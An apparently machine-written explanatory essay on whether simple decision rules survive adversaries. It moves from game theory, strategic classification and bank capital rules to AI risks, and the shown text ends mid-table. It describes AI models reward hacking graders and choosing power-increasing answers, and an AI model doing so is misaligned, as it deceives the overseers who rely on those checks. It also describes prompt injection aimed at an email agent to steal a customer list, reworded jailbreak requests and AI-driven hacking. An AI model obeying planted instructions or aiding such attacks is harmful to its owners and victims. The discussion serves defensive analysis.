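Gigerenzer recommends simple rules for large worlds, where nobody can list everything that might happen. Such rules sometimes predict better than complex models. The recency rule, for example, predicted flu better than Google Flu Trends. In *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003), the philosopher Kim Sterelny objected that researchers had tested simple rules mostly on problems in which nothing competes or responds, such as catching a ball. He thought the rules would go wrong against intelligent competitors, as when someone tries to catch a liar.

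*Heuristics* (Neth and Gigerenzer, 2015) describes how a fielder can catch a ball by fixing her eyes on it and running so that the viewing angle stays constant. She doesn't need to estimate speed, wind or spin. The rule works partly because the ball doesn't change course when she starts running. A liar, however, can find out which signs people look for and avoid showing them. If people trust anyone who looks them in the eye, for example, liars will learn to do so.

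### How rivals spoil a cue

In Sterelny's account of how intelligence evolved, animals often gain by hiding information from their rivals or sending false signals, which pollutes the information that others rely on. *The Evolution of the Human Mind*, Browne's critical notice of Sterelny's book, gives the example of ants that carry their dead out of the nest. The ants respond to a single cue, the oleic acid that a decaying ant gives off. This takes very little effort and works well as long as only dead ants smell of oleic acid. If a rival could put the acid on living ants, the colony would throw out its own workers.

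Browne explains that systems relying on a single cue do well in stable settings where information is easy to read, but break easily in hostile ones. An animal can protect itself by tracking several cues, so that it can rely on the others when a rival corrupts one.

That seems to count against rules that use few cues, but a simple rule can combine several, like the doctor's rule of counting good and bad signs with equal weight. How hard the cues are for a rival to fake matters more than how many there are, so one cue that is hard to fake may protect better than ten that are easy.

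### Ten ways to play a game once

Some of Gigerenzer's colleagues have tested Sterelny's objection. In *A Map of Ecologically Rational Heuristics for Uncertain Strategic Worlds*, Spiliopoulos and Hertwig (2020) compared ten policies for choosing moves in simulated games where two players move at the same time and play each other only once. One of the simplest policies, Level-1, ignores the opponent's payoffs and picks the move with the best average payoff for the player, as if the opponent chose at random. The most complex, Nash equilibrium play, looks for a pair of moves from which neither player could gain by switching alone, and plays its own move from that pair.

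A game from their paper shows the difference. The player chooses Up, Middle or Down, and the opponent chooses Left, Centre or Right. Each cell gives the player's payoff, then the opponent's.

| | Player chooses Up | Player chooses Middle | Player chooses Down |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Opponent chooses Left** | 58, 57 | 34, 46 | 70, 74 |
| **Opponent chooses Centre** | 32, 89 | 23, 31 | 41, 12 |
| **Opponent chooses Right** | 94, 41 | 37, 16 | 23, 53 |

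A Level-1 player chooses Up because it has the highest average payoff, 61, compared with 45 for Down and 31 for Middle. A Nash player chooses Down because Down and Left is the only pair of moves from which neither side would switch. If the opponent plays Left, the Nash player earns 70, while a Level-1 player would have earned 58. But if the opponent plays Right, perhaps through carelessness, the Nash player earns 23, while a Level-1 player would have earned 94.

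Spiliopoulos and Hertwig ran 25,000 random games in each of many settings. Players had between two and 20 moves, up to 80% of the payoffs were missing, and the two players' interests could be aligned, unrelated or in conflict. The table shows four policies' average scores against all ten policies, and each one's lowest score against any single policy. MaxMin is a simple rule that picks the move whose worst payoff is highest.

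| Policy | All games: average | All games: worst opponent | Conflict games: average | Conflict games: worst opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level-1 | 27.4 | 7.9 | 16.0 | −23.5 |
| Nash equilibrium | 21.2 | 2.2 | 1.9 | −8.7 |
| MaxMin | 17.5 | 11.5 | 12.5 | 3.8 |
| Random choice | 1.3 | −5.4 | −4.3 | −15.3 |

Level-1's performance also depended less on who the opponents were. The researchers ranked the policies under every possible mix of opponents, with 100 as the best possible rank. Level-1 averaged 76, while Nash play averaged 54.

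These results are good evidence against the claim that simple rules must fail whenever another player is involved, but they are much less reassuring about opponents who lie. When interests conflicted, Level-1's worst result was lower than that of random choice. MaxMin, another simple rule, was the most robust in those cases, so a player who expects hostility might do well to use a simple but more pessimistic rule.

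The Nash policy was also handicapped because it considered only equilibria in which each player makes one definite move, and chose at random when a game had none. It had to choose at random in 93% of conflict games with 20 moves per player. When Spiliopoulos and Hertwig counted only games with such an equilibrium, Nash play was among the best policies on average, although it trailed Level-1 in the worst case.

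### An opponent who learns the rule

The simulated opponents followed fixed policies and did not adapt to the player. Suppose the opponent in the example has learned that the player always uses Level-1. She expects Up and chooses Centre, which gives her 89 and the player 32, the least the player can get from Up. Level-2, one of the ten policies, does this without learning, because it assumes the other player uses Level-1 and chooses the best reply to it. The presence of Level-2 among the opponents probably explains much of Level-1's poor worst-case score in conflict games.

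Spiliopoulos and Hertwig did not simulate learning. They expect Level-1 to remain important in many settings, but accept that where players benefit from outguessing an opponent, a population of Level-1 players would encourage Level-2 players, who would in turn encourage Level-3. In *Ecological rationality and economics*, Ortmann and Spiliopoulos (2023) describe recent work on how rules and environments shape each other. Earlier research had treated the environment as fixed, and Sterelny had complained about much the same gap twenty years before.

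The simulations also left out players who randomise on purpose. Spiliopoulos and Hertwig doubted that people choose this way, quoting the economist Ariel Rubinstein: "Outside of Las Vegas we do not spin roulettes." Computing time was another reason, since finding every equilibrium of a single game with 20 moves per player takes over eight hours.

In small problems, though, randomising can be easy. Suppose a guard can watch only one of two storerooms each night. One holds goods worth £10,000 and the other £6,000, and a thief will empty whichever room he tries if she isn't there. A Level-1 guard assumes that the thief chooses at random, so she always watches the £10,000 room. Once he has noticed, he takes £6,000 every night. If she instead draws lots each evening, with a five-in-eight chance of watching the richer room, he can expect only £3,750 from either:

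$$\tfrac{3}{8}\times 10{,}000=\tfrac{5}{8}\times 6{,}000=3{,}750.$$

Like the gambler in the rigged casino, the thief can know the odds without knowing tonight's choice. The Level-1 guard loses more because the thief can predict her, not because her rule is simple. A complex model that always sent her to the same room would do no better.

### When people can change their own scores

Someone who tries to get past a decision rule counts as an opponent even if they don't steal, lie or break any rules. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that wants to predict which applicants will do well. Children from homes with many books tend to do better, so the number of books should be a useful cue. But if parents know that the school counts books, they can fill the attic with ones that nobody reads.

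In the model, the school publishes its rule, and each applicant then decides whether to change what the rule measures. Acceptance is worth 1 to the applicant and rejection −1, so an applicant who would otherwise be rejected gains 2 by getting in. Such an applicant moves from $x$ to an accepted score $y$ only if the cost $c(x,y)$ is below 2.

Suppose the school wants families who had at least about 100 books before they heard of the rule, and each extra book costs a family 0.04 units. A family will then buy up to 49 books to get in. The table compares two published cutoffs.

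| Books at first | Cutoff of 100 | Cutoff of 150 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | Rejected (would cost 2.4) | Rejected (would cost 4.4) |
| 60 | Buys 40 for 1.6 and gets in | Rejected (would cost 3.6) |
| 90 | Buys 10 for 0.4 and gets in | Rejected (would cost 2.4) |
| 110 | Gets in | Buys 40 for 1.6 and gets in |
| 160 | Gets in | Gets in |

If the school sets the obvious cutoff of 100 books, it admits everyone who started with more than 50. Raising the cutoff to 150 limits admission to those who started with more than 100, as the school wanted. But honest families that already had more than 100 books may then have to buy more. A family with 110, for example, has to buy 40.

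Hardt and colleagues prove that a single cutoff is the best possible rule for a whole class of costs. A simple case is when every state $x$ has a price $g(x)$, and moving up costs the difference in price:

$$c(x,y)=\max\{0,\;g(y)-g(x)\}.$$

Applicants who need to change will move to the cheapest profile on the school's list of acceptable profiles, however elaborate the list is. Only that profile's price affects who gets in, so the school may as well accept everyone whose profile has at least that price. It can find the right cutoff by trying different ones on past examples and allowing for how far applicants will move. In such cases, a complex rule doesn't help the school. Even the best rule may be poor if a profile's price has little to do with how well the child will do at school.

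### Cues that are expensive to fake

The example with books works because everyone pays the same known price and the price is fairly high. If each book cost only 0.001 units, a family could buy nearly 2,000, so the school would have to raise its cutoff to about 2,100. In the model, the rule would be as accurate as before. But a family that paid 10% less per book than expected could reach the cutoff starting with no books, and a family that paid 10% more and started with 200 would give up.

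At the original price, the same differences in cost would misplace only families within about five or six books of the line. A cue therefore protects a rule when it costs so much to fake, compared with the prize, that people will shift it only a little relative to the real differences between them. Raising the prize has the same effect as making the cue cheaper to fake. The chip on a bank card is a cue that has stayed expensive to fake.

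Hardt and colleagues tested the idea on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. Half of the reviews were spam, and the test used 15 features of each one. They guessed how much a spammer would lose by changing each feature. He would lose almost nothing by writing more words, but much more by removing a link, because the message may exist only to get people to click on it.

They compared their rule with a support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, while simulated spammers altered their reviews. Their rule was more accurate even when there was little gaming and their estimates of how hard each feature was to alter were quite wrong. However, both rules were weighted sums of the same 15 features, so the test shows the value of putting weight on cues that are hard to alter, not of using fewer cues. The simulated spammers also could not invent a new kind of message.

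When costs can take any form, there may be no practical way to find the best rule. Hardt and colleagues prove that even getting close to it is NP-hard, which means that no known method does so efficiently in every case. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that, under a standard assumption, no efficient method can always find even a locally best rule, one that no small change would improve. These results concern the hardest cases, and a particular school or bank may face an easier one.

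### Hiding the rule

Hardt and colleagues write that secrecy "is not a robust solution", because rules leak and outsiders can often work them out from who gets into the school. A simple rule, such as the school's cutoff, is especially easy to work out. Someone who can submit test scores between 0 and 1,000 can find a hidden cutoff in ten tries by halving the remaining range each time.

Combining many cues gives a secret rule some extra protection, because the rule takes longer to work out. But an opponent rarely needs to work out the whole rule. The scammer who tried 200 wordings needed only one that passed, and he never learned why it did. Secrecy also hurts honest people, who can't tell what they need to improve, and the law sometimes requires organisations to disclose their rules.

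*Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) studies a compromise in which the school announces several possible rules, including the one it actually uses. The best announcement depends on what applicants already believe, and finding it is also NP-hard if those beliefs can take any form.

Random checks can work even when everyone knows about them. Suppose the school keeps its cutoff at 100 but announces that it will investigate half of all applicants, chosen at random, and reject anyone who bought books to get in. If the investigations always detect this, a family that buys books has an even chance of acceptance. Its expected gain falls from 2 to 1, so it will buy at most 24 books instead of 49. If the school investigates a share $q$ of applicants, the expected gain is $2(1-q)$. Unlike the higher cutoff, random checks don't force the family with 110 books to buy more, but the school has to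 pay for the investigations.

### The dispute over bank capital

Bank regulators face a similar choice between simple and complex rules. A bank has to fund part of its lending with capital, which is mostly shareholders' money and absorbs losses before depositors do. Banks often prefer to hold less capital than regulators want, so they gain from a rule that underestimates their risk.

Under Basel I, a 1988 international agreement, regulators sorted loans into four broad classes. Every £100 lent to a company required £8 of capital, and every £100 of mortgages required £4. Basel II, published in 2004, let banks use their own models to estimate how likely borrowers were to default. A formula then set the capital so that losses should exceed it only once in a thousand years. For a large bank, the number of calculations grew from single figures to hundreds of thousands or more.

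In *Taking uncertainty seriously*, a 2014 Bank of England paper, Aikman, Galesic, Gigerenzer and colleagues tested these approaches on simulated company loans. They used records of bond defaults from 1920 to 2011 to generate 100 histories, each 100,000 years long. Losses exceeded the bank's capital in 1% of years, ten times the intended rate, when the model learned from the latest five years of data, but never did so under Basel I.

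That comparison favours Basel I, because the model required about a third less capital. But the researchers also scaled down a simple rule based on credit ratings until it required the same capital on average as the model, and the rule still did better. Defaults come in clusters, so after five quiet years the model's data no longer included the last crisis. The model then cut the capital requirement, sometimes just before the next crisis.

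The model met its target when it had about 20 years of data. Setting a minimum for its estimated default rates also helped a lot. For the riskiest loans, the model failed in 6.4% of years, compared with 30% for Basel I, but the model required two to three times as much capital.

Neth and Gigerenzer go further and write that large banks' risk models "missed every crisis and prevented none". The simulation supports a narrower claim, that models do badly when they have little data and defaults are rare but clustered. It provides no evidence about opponents, because the simulated defaults came from the historical record regardless of which rule was in force. Aikman and colleagues say they left out two ways banks might respond, by choosing their model's settings to get a lower requirement or by shifting towards riskier loans that the rule treats as safe.

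Under the Basel II formula, a bank could reduce its required capital by adjusting its model. For a £100 company loan that lasts two and a half years, on which the bank would lose 45% if the borrower defaulted, lowering the estimated default rate from 1% to 0.5% cuts the required capital from about £7.39 to £5.57. A regulator would find it hard to prove the new estimate wrong, because 200 such loans with a true default rate of 1% would produce one default or none in about four years out of ten, even if the defaults were independent.

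Aikman and colleagues note that some banks' risk weights for mortgages had fallen as low as 5%, compared with 50% under Basel I. At 5%, a £100 mortgage needs only 40p of capital. Regulators in Sweden and Norway responded by proposing minimum weights of 15% and 35%. The low weights are consistent with gaming, but they could also reflect many years of few defaults.

Banks can game a simple capital rule without underreporting their risk, as they would with a complex model, because they can take on extra risk that the rule doesn't require them to report. Under Basel I, a bank needed £8 of capital for every £100 it lent to a company, whether the company was safe or shaky, and shaky companies paid more interest. Critics argued that this encouraged banks to keep their riskiest loans, and their concern helped bring about Basel II.

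Aikman and colleagues also studied 116 large banks, 42 of which failed in the financial crisis between 2007 and 2009. Simple measures often predicted the failures better than more complex ones. One of the simple measures was the leverage ratio, which divides capital by total assets and treats every loan alike.

This is evidence for simple measures, but it comes from a time when the main international requirement used risk-weighted assets. Banks therefore had more reason to manage their risk-weighted ratio than their leverage ratio, and the leverage ratio may have predicted well partly because fewer banks were trying to improve it. If regulators made it the main requirement, it could become less informative. The risk-weighted ratios in the comparison also used Basel I's few broad classes, so the test provides little evidence about the models that banks built under Basel II.

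In *Regulatory complexity, uncertainty and systemic risk*, Trapanese argues for simpler regulation and sees the final version of Basel III as a step towards it. But regulators can use simple rules and complex models together. If a bank has to meet both a model-based capital requirement and a simple minimum, understating its default rates won't reduce the capital it needs below the minimum. Moving into riskier loans to exploit the minimum will raise the model-based requirement, unless the bank understates the risk of those loans too.

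## Which kind of novelty do deployed AI systems meet?

A public chatbot receives text from almost anyone, for almost any purpose, whereas a capital rule applies only to banks, and we know roughly what banks want from it. One person asks the chatbot for a wedding speech in a rare dialect, while another rewords a request for a poison recipe after the chatbot refuses it. Both requests could be unlike anything in the training data, but only the second is adversarial.

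Even very unlikely failures happen when a system has enough users. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) points out that developers typically test a model on hundreds or thousands of requests, while deployed models process billions a day. If a model gives a dangerous answer to one request in a billion and receives two billion a day, it will give about two dangerous answers every day. A test of 1,000 requests would have a one-in-a-million chance of revealing the problem. By the rule of three, developers would need about three billion test requests without a dangerous answer to be 95% confident that the rate was below one in a billion.

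### Forecasting rare failures from a small test

A conventional test sends each request once and records whether the answer was harmful. But language models choose their words partly at random, so a request that a model refuses once might succeed on the thousandth try. Jones and colleagues therefore measure how likely each request is to produce the unwanted behaviour, which they call its elicitation probability. Two requests that the model refuses in a test may have very different elicitation probabilities, such as one in a thousand and one in a billion.

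They then use extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one request in $n$ exceeds. The theory allows three basic shapes for the far end of a distribution. Jones and colleagues assume one of them, the Gumbel, for a rescaled version of the probabilities, which gives

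$$-\ln Q(n)=C\,n^{-k}.$$

They estimate the constants $C$ and $k$ from the ten test requests with the highest probabilities. As $n$ grows, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero and $Q(n)$ rises towards 1.

Suppose one request in 100 has an elicitation probability above $10^{-6}$, and one in 1,000 has a probability above $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. The formula predicts that it will shrink by another third each time the number of requests grows tenfold.

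| Number of requests, $n$ | Elicitation probability that one request in $n$ exceeds |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1 million | 6.5% |
| 1 billion | 45% |

In this made-up example, developers who tried 1,000 requests once each would probably see no harmful answers. But among a billion requests, they should expect one that gets a harmful answer in nearly half of attempts.

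To test the method on misuse, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 of the requests to predict what would happen with 10,000 or more. They also tried a simpler method, which fits a bell curve to the rescaled probabilities of all the test requests instead of using only the highest. The table shows the factor by which each method's forecasts were typically too high or too low. The last two rows are for forecasts made from 1,000 requests.

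| Forecast | Extreme-value method | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst request | 50 | 250 |
| How common requests above a chosen danger level are | 6 | 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer | 20 | 320 |

The forecasts were off by a factor of 50 on average, but most of these probabilities were tiny, and the forecasts for the worst request were off by less than two percentage points on average. They were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, so a minority of very large errors accounts for much of the factor of 50. Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous ones because they give developers false confidence. This happened in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

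Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful answer, which is quick to compute. In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku. They predicted whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time, and were right in 75% of cases.

The method also worked for failures that nobody was trying to cause. The researchers generated 100,000 sets of standing instructions like those a company might give an assistant for sales or medical work. They forecast how likely the worst set was to make the model choose, for example, an answer that would increase its own power. The forecasts were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the bell curve. The model was answering multiple-choice questions, so it might behave differently in a real task.

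### What an opponent does to the forecast

Jones and colleagues assume that requests in deployment come from the same distribution, $P$, as the test requests, and that only their number grows. Their misuse requests were hostile, but the model that wrote them never learned which ones worked, so they count as chance variation under the $P$ versus $P_f$ test, like the swerves of Wiener's bomber pilots.

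A person whose request is refused can reword it and share any version that works. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real adversaries may adapt their requests to the model, but they did not study how well their forecasts would hold up if that happened. The forecasts are therefore estimates of how bad outcomes will get if nobody adapts their requests in response to the model's answers.

Opponents also don't need a request that works reliably. The forecasts count each request once, but an opponent can send the same request thousands of times, even if it rarely works. Companies can make this harder by closing accounts that keep sending requests the model refuses.

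The forecasts could still help to reveal an opponent. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability while a model is in use. If dangerous requests suddenly become much more common than last month's data predicted, either ordinary use has changed or people have started sharing a method that works. Developers would need to look at the requests to find out which.

### Instructions hidden in what an agent reads

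In misuse, the opponent is the user. Agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks such as answering email or booking travel, can also face opponents who are strangers to both the user and the developer. An agent reads web pages and messages that other people wrote. Its language model receives that text along with the owner's instructions and can fail to distinguish the two. In an attack called prompt injection, someone plants instructions in material that an agent is likely to read.

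An AI agent can mistake text it reads for an instruction even when nobody is trying to trick it. Suppose an agent is sorting a company's inbox and opens a newsletter that ends "please forward this to all your colleagues". The writer was addressing people, but the agent might send the newsletter to the whole company. A thief who wanted the customer list would write a message for the agent and try different wordings until one worked. Training the agent on more ordinary mail should reduce accidental errors, but it would help less against the thief, who can keep testing wordings that the training didn't cover.

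The thief also has better opportunities to practise than early spammers did. If many companies build their agents on the same commercial model, he can open his own account, find a wording that works there, and send it to all of those agents. Keeping the model's internals secret doesn't prevent this. The altered pictures described earlier misled several leading commercial models even though the attackers couldn't see the models' internals.

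### When AI does the searching

AI systems are also getting better at finding errors in other software. Anthropic regularly runs its models against about a thousand open-source projects and grades the worst crash each model can cause, from a basic crash (tier 1) to complete control of the program (tier 5). The models get one attempt at each of about 7,000 entry points, the places where a program accepts data. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 each caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes in tiers 1 and 2, and one in tier 3. A newer model, Mythos Preview, caused 595 crashes in tiers 1 and 2 and took complete control of ten programs.

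Mild crashes roughly doubled, while complete takeovers rose from none to ten. A company that tracked only the total would have underestimated the change. Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview for this work and attributes the skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. Later models built for quite different purposes may therefore also be better at finding flaws.

Criminals have started to use such tools. On 24 November 2026 the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that use AI, according to Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The attackers combine hacking tools that security testers originally used for defence with cheap open models or access bought from illegal resellers. One such tool was reportedly behind an October breach at the European Commission.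 The NCSC said that the tools work faster than people, search exhaustively, learn immediately from their failures and cost little to run.

However, the NCSC also said that none of the weaknesses were new, and that the tools gave typical attackers no capability they couldn't already get. Standard security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. But an attacker could now find in minutes a forgotten access key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) similarly predicts that AI will make attackers faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals.

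This judgement covers only the attacks that someone noticed. The NCSC says current tools are noisy and therefore easy to detect, but future ones may not be. An attacker who used AI to find a new weakness and exploited it quietly would be less likely to show up in the NCSC's evidence.

A week later, the NCSC reported that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The test contained no planted flaw, so the models had to find a way in that nobody had prepared for them. This was a test and not a criminal attack, but it makes new weaknesses a more pressing concern. It suggests that attackers in November's incidents used familiar weaknesses because those were enough, not because AI could find no others. The NCSC advised organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and to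 install security fixes within hours.

### Does cheaper search create new opponents?

Whether a small business with a badly protected server was attacked used to be close to a matter of chance, because few criminals would spend days studying its computers. Suppose that one business in 100 has a weakness that would earn a criminal £2,000. Each business he checks is then worth £20 to him on average. He loses money if a check takes £200 of a skilled person's time, but makes an average of £18 per business if an AI tool does it for £2.

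The businesses now have an opponent, even though they have changed nothing themselves. Ten years without incident are weak evidence about what will happen next, because nobody was looking for weaknesses during those years. KataGo's record before Wang's attack was misleading for the same reason. Making weaknesses easier to search for can therefore move a setting from the indifferent column of the earlier table to the opposed one.

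Deployed AI systems meet adversarially generated novelty only where someone gains from their errors. A person could search a simulator for ways to make driverless cars stop, but would need a reason to do so, such as demanding money from the operator.

Defenders can also search for flaws. In early November Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said that developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month. Martin (2026) also reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet observed a matching rise in exploitation, so developers seem to have found many flaws before criminals used them. If the supply of flaws is small enough, developers could eventually remove most of them, as with the shorter of Koopman's two lists. But each update can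 add new flaws, and a fix protects only the customers who install it.

Attackers may have an advantage for now. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that David Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. One likely reason is that defenders have more to lose from mistakes. An attacker whose tool fails on 99 businesses can move on to the next, while a defensive tool that wrongly shuts down a hospital's computers may do as much damage as an attack.

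### Proofs that cover every input

Developers often check software by fuzz testing, which feeds a program huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs and looks for crashes. This gives good evidence about accidental failures, but an attacker may still find a failure after a billion clean tests. Formal verification instead uses a mathematical proof to cover every permitted input.

Suppose a program copies a file name into 100 memory slots, numbered 0 to 99, and checks that the slot number is below 100 before it writes each character. We can prove without testing any names that the program never writes outside those slots, however long the name is. If the programmer had written "at most 100" by mistake, the proof would fail, and a name with 101 characters would overwrite whatever comes next in memory. Ordinary use might never reveal the bug because few people use such long names, but an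 attacker would choose one on purpose.

In the earlier notation, a complete proof shows that no permitted input is in $E_f$, the set of inputs that $f$ gets wrong, so $P(E_f)$ and $P_f(E_f)$ are both zero. An opponent can change how often each permitted input arrives, but none of them makes $f$ fail.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project to prove such properties for 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs reuse. This kind of work historically took years of expert effort. Anthropic and its partner Theorem started from existing fuzz tests and had the model Claude prove that the compiled test programs would finish normally on any input under 64 MB. The proofs covered 239 entry points and took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test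 Entry Points* (2026). Testing could not have covered every possible input, because the number of possible inputs to each program has more than 150 million digits.

OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Claude, while trying to formally verify existing software, found and fixed hundreds of errors that fuzz testing had missed. This is direct evidence that software with a clean test record can still contain many errors. Anthropic also published specifications for the programs that Claude couldn't verify.

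The proofs run to about 180 million lines, far more than anyone could review. The computer scientist Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that nobody has to review them, because a small program called a proof checker rejects any proof with an invalid step, and the AI then tries again. Retrying also got the scammer past the spam filter, but only because the filter had errors to find. A proof checker is small enough for people to verify, so an AI that keeps trying should end up with either a valid proof or none.

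### What lies outside the proof

A proof holds only under its assumptions. Anthropic's proofs cover programs that do one thing at a time, with a fixed amount of memory, on a mathematical model of Linux and a RISC-V processor. OpenNET lists several sources of trouble that the proofs leave out, including programs that do several things at once and malfunctioning hardware.

Most personal computers and servers use x86 processors, which are harder to model than RISC-V. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a proof that covers an x86 program on Linux from start to finish. Like Anthropic's proofs, it deals with the compiled program that the processor runs, so the result holds even if the compiler, which translates a programmer's code into machine instructions, has bugs.

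A verified program can still fail because of the software it depends on. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzz testing a verified version of zlib, a widely used compression library. The test found a memory error in the Lean runtime, which the program needed to run but the proof had not covered.

The specification, the statement of what the program should do, can also be incomplete. A program that never crashes may still send a customer's records to the wrong person. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) describe how an Anthropic engineer had Claude translate the company's agent-building software into formal languages. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of fixes. Tolmach and Klaus think this is an excellent way to find bugs, but that it doesn't establish that the software is correct. They argue that as AI makes proofs easier to write,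 the hard part becomes deciding what to prove and which assumptions to make.

Gaps like these matter more when there is an opponent. If memory errors cause half of a program's accidental failures, proving that they can't happen will halve those failures, because the other causes will be as common as before. But an attacker who relied on memory errors can switch to one of the other causes, as card fraudsters did after banks introduced the chip. Many attacks never needed a memory error. For example, a proof that a program cannot crash would not have protected the forgotten keys that the NCSC described.

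Proofs are also hard to apply to a chatbot's answers, because nobody can write a complete definition of a harmful request or a good reply. Developers can still prove things about the ordinary software around a model. For example, they could give an agent a payment tool that blocks any transfer above £100 unless a person approves it, and prove that the block holds whatever text the model produces. The limit would work equally well whether the agent misread an honest invoice or followed a thief's hidden instructions. But if the specification didn't limit the number of transfers, the thief could have the agent make a thousand payments of £99, which an honest mistake would be very unlikely to cause.

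## Can an AI system itself be the opponent?

A thief who hides instructions in an email turns an AI agent against its owner, but an agent could also work against its owner without a thief. People who train and supervise AI systems rely on checks such as automated tests, human ratings, or a second model that reads the first one's output. Every check has errors. To apply the $P$ versus $P_f$ test here, let $f$ be the overseer's check and $E_f$ the set of bad outputs it wrongly passes. The inputs to $f$ come from the AI system.

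Researchers disagree about what would bring a system's outputs into $E_f$. The system may make mistakes, some of which the check happens to miss. Training may favour outputs in $E_f$, because it rewards whatever passes the check. Or the system may represent what its overseers are trying to prevent and act against them.

### Failures that resemble accidents

Language models often fail in ways that serve no goal at all. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether very capable systems will fail by steadily pursuing the wrong goal or by being a "hot mess" whose actions further no goal. They gave a model the same task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

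$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}.$$

Bias is how far the model's average answer lies from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from each other. Gigerenzer used these terms for models retrained on new data, but here the model stays the same and only the run changes. The study's main measure, error-incoherence, is the share of the error that comes from variance.

Suppose three agents each have instructions to pay a supplier £100. Every payment in the table is wrong by £10, so the agents have the same average squared error.

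| What the agent pays | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| £110 every time | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| £110 three times in four, otherwise £90 | 25 | 75 | 75% |
| £110 or £90 equally often | 0 | 100 | 100% |

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models, all from 2025, on science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned or acted, the more incoherent its errors became. This could have been because hard questions take longer, so the researchers also compared long and short runs on the same question. The long runs were about as accurate as the short ones, but their errors were much less consistent.

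Larger models were not reliably more coherent. On easy questions, larger models made more consistent errors, but on the hardest questions their errors were about as inconsistent as those of smaller models or more so, although that trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. As the networks grew, bias fell much faster than variance, meaning that they learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to move towards it consistently.

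The researchers think we should expect this, because a language model is not built to pursue a goal and has to be trained to do so, and because small deviations build up over a long task unless something corrects them. They therefore expect advanced AI to cause unpredictable industrial accidents more often than it consistently pursues a goal nobody intended.

However, the measure can miss a consistent bias. The middle agent in the table counts as 75% incoherent, but it overpays by £5 on average, so its owner's losses add up over many payments. Running an exam question 30 times would also fail to reveal a system that misbehaved only in rare situations where it could gain something.

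Hägele and colleagues point out a more important limit in their own work. They believe the scoring in their tasks matched what people wanted, but they worry that where the training objective is wrong, the resulting bias would come to dominate as other errors shrink. They conclude that their results make research on reward hacking more important.

### How training finds the gaps in a grader

Inconsistent behaviour also gives training something to select from. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. If some attempts score well by exploiting a flaw in the grader, which is called reward hacking, training strengthens that behaviour too. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) write in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that developers' own reports show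 recent leading models still do this. Reward hacking requires no intention to cheat, only variation and retention, as when a virus evolves past immunity.

Suppose that a model cheats on one in 1,000 attempts at a programming task, that cheating always passes, and that honest attempts pass 10% of the time. If each round of training made behaviour more common in proportion to how often it passed, the odds of cheating would rise tenfold per round, and half of all attempts would be cheats after three rounds. If honest attempts passed half the time, reaching that point would take ten rounds. Cheating therefore spreads fastest on tasks that the model can't yet do honestly.

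Real training changes a model less abruptly, but the same two quantities seem to matter. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows from population genetics to predict how a behaviour changes during reinforcement learning, based on how common it was beforehand and how much advantage the reward gives it. A related equation for the reward, fitted to a single training run, predicted the gains across 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79.

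Selection continues after training because people keep some versions of a system and discard others. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) treats a model's copies and successive versions as a lineage in which only rewarded behaviour is copied.

### Telling luck from exploitation

Luck can also produce an undeserved high score. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four ways this can happen, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) both summarise. The examples below involve a company that scores programs automatically.

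| Variant | Why the score and the goal part ways | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The score is an imperfect guide, so the top scorers are partly lucky | A faulty program passes because the test happened to use easy inputs |
| Extremal | The link between score and goal breaks down at extreme values | Short programs are usually clearer, but the very shortest are unreadable |
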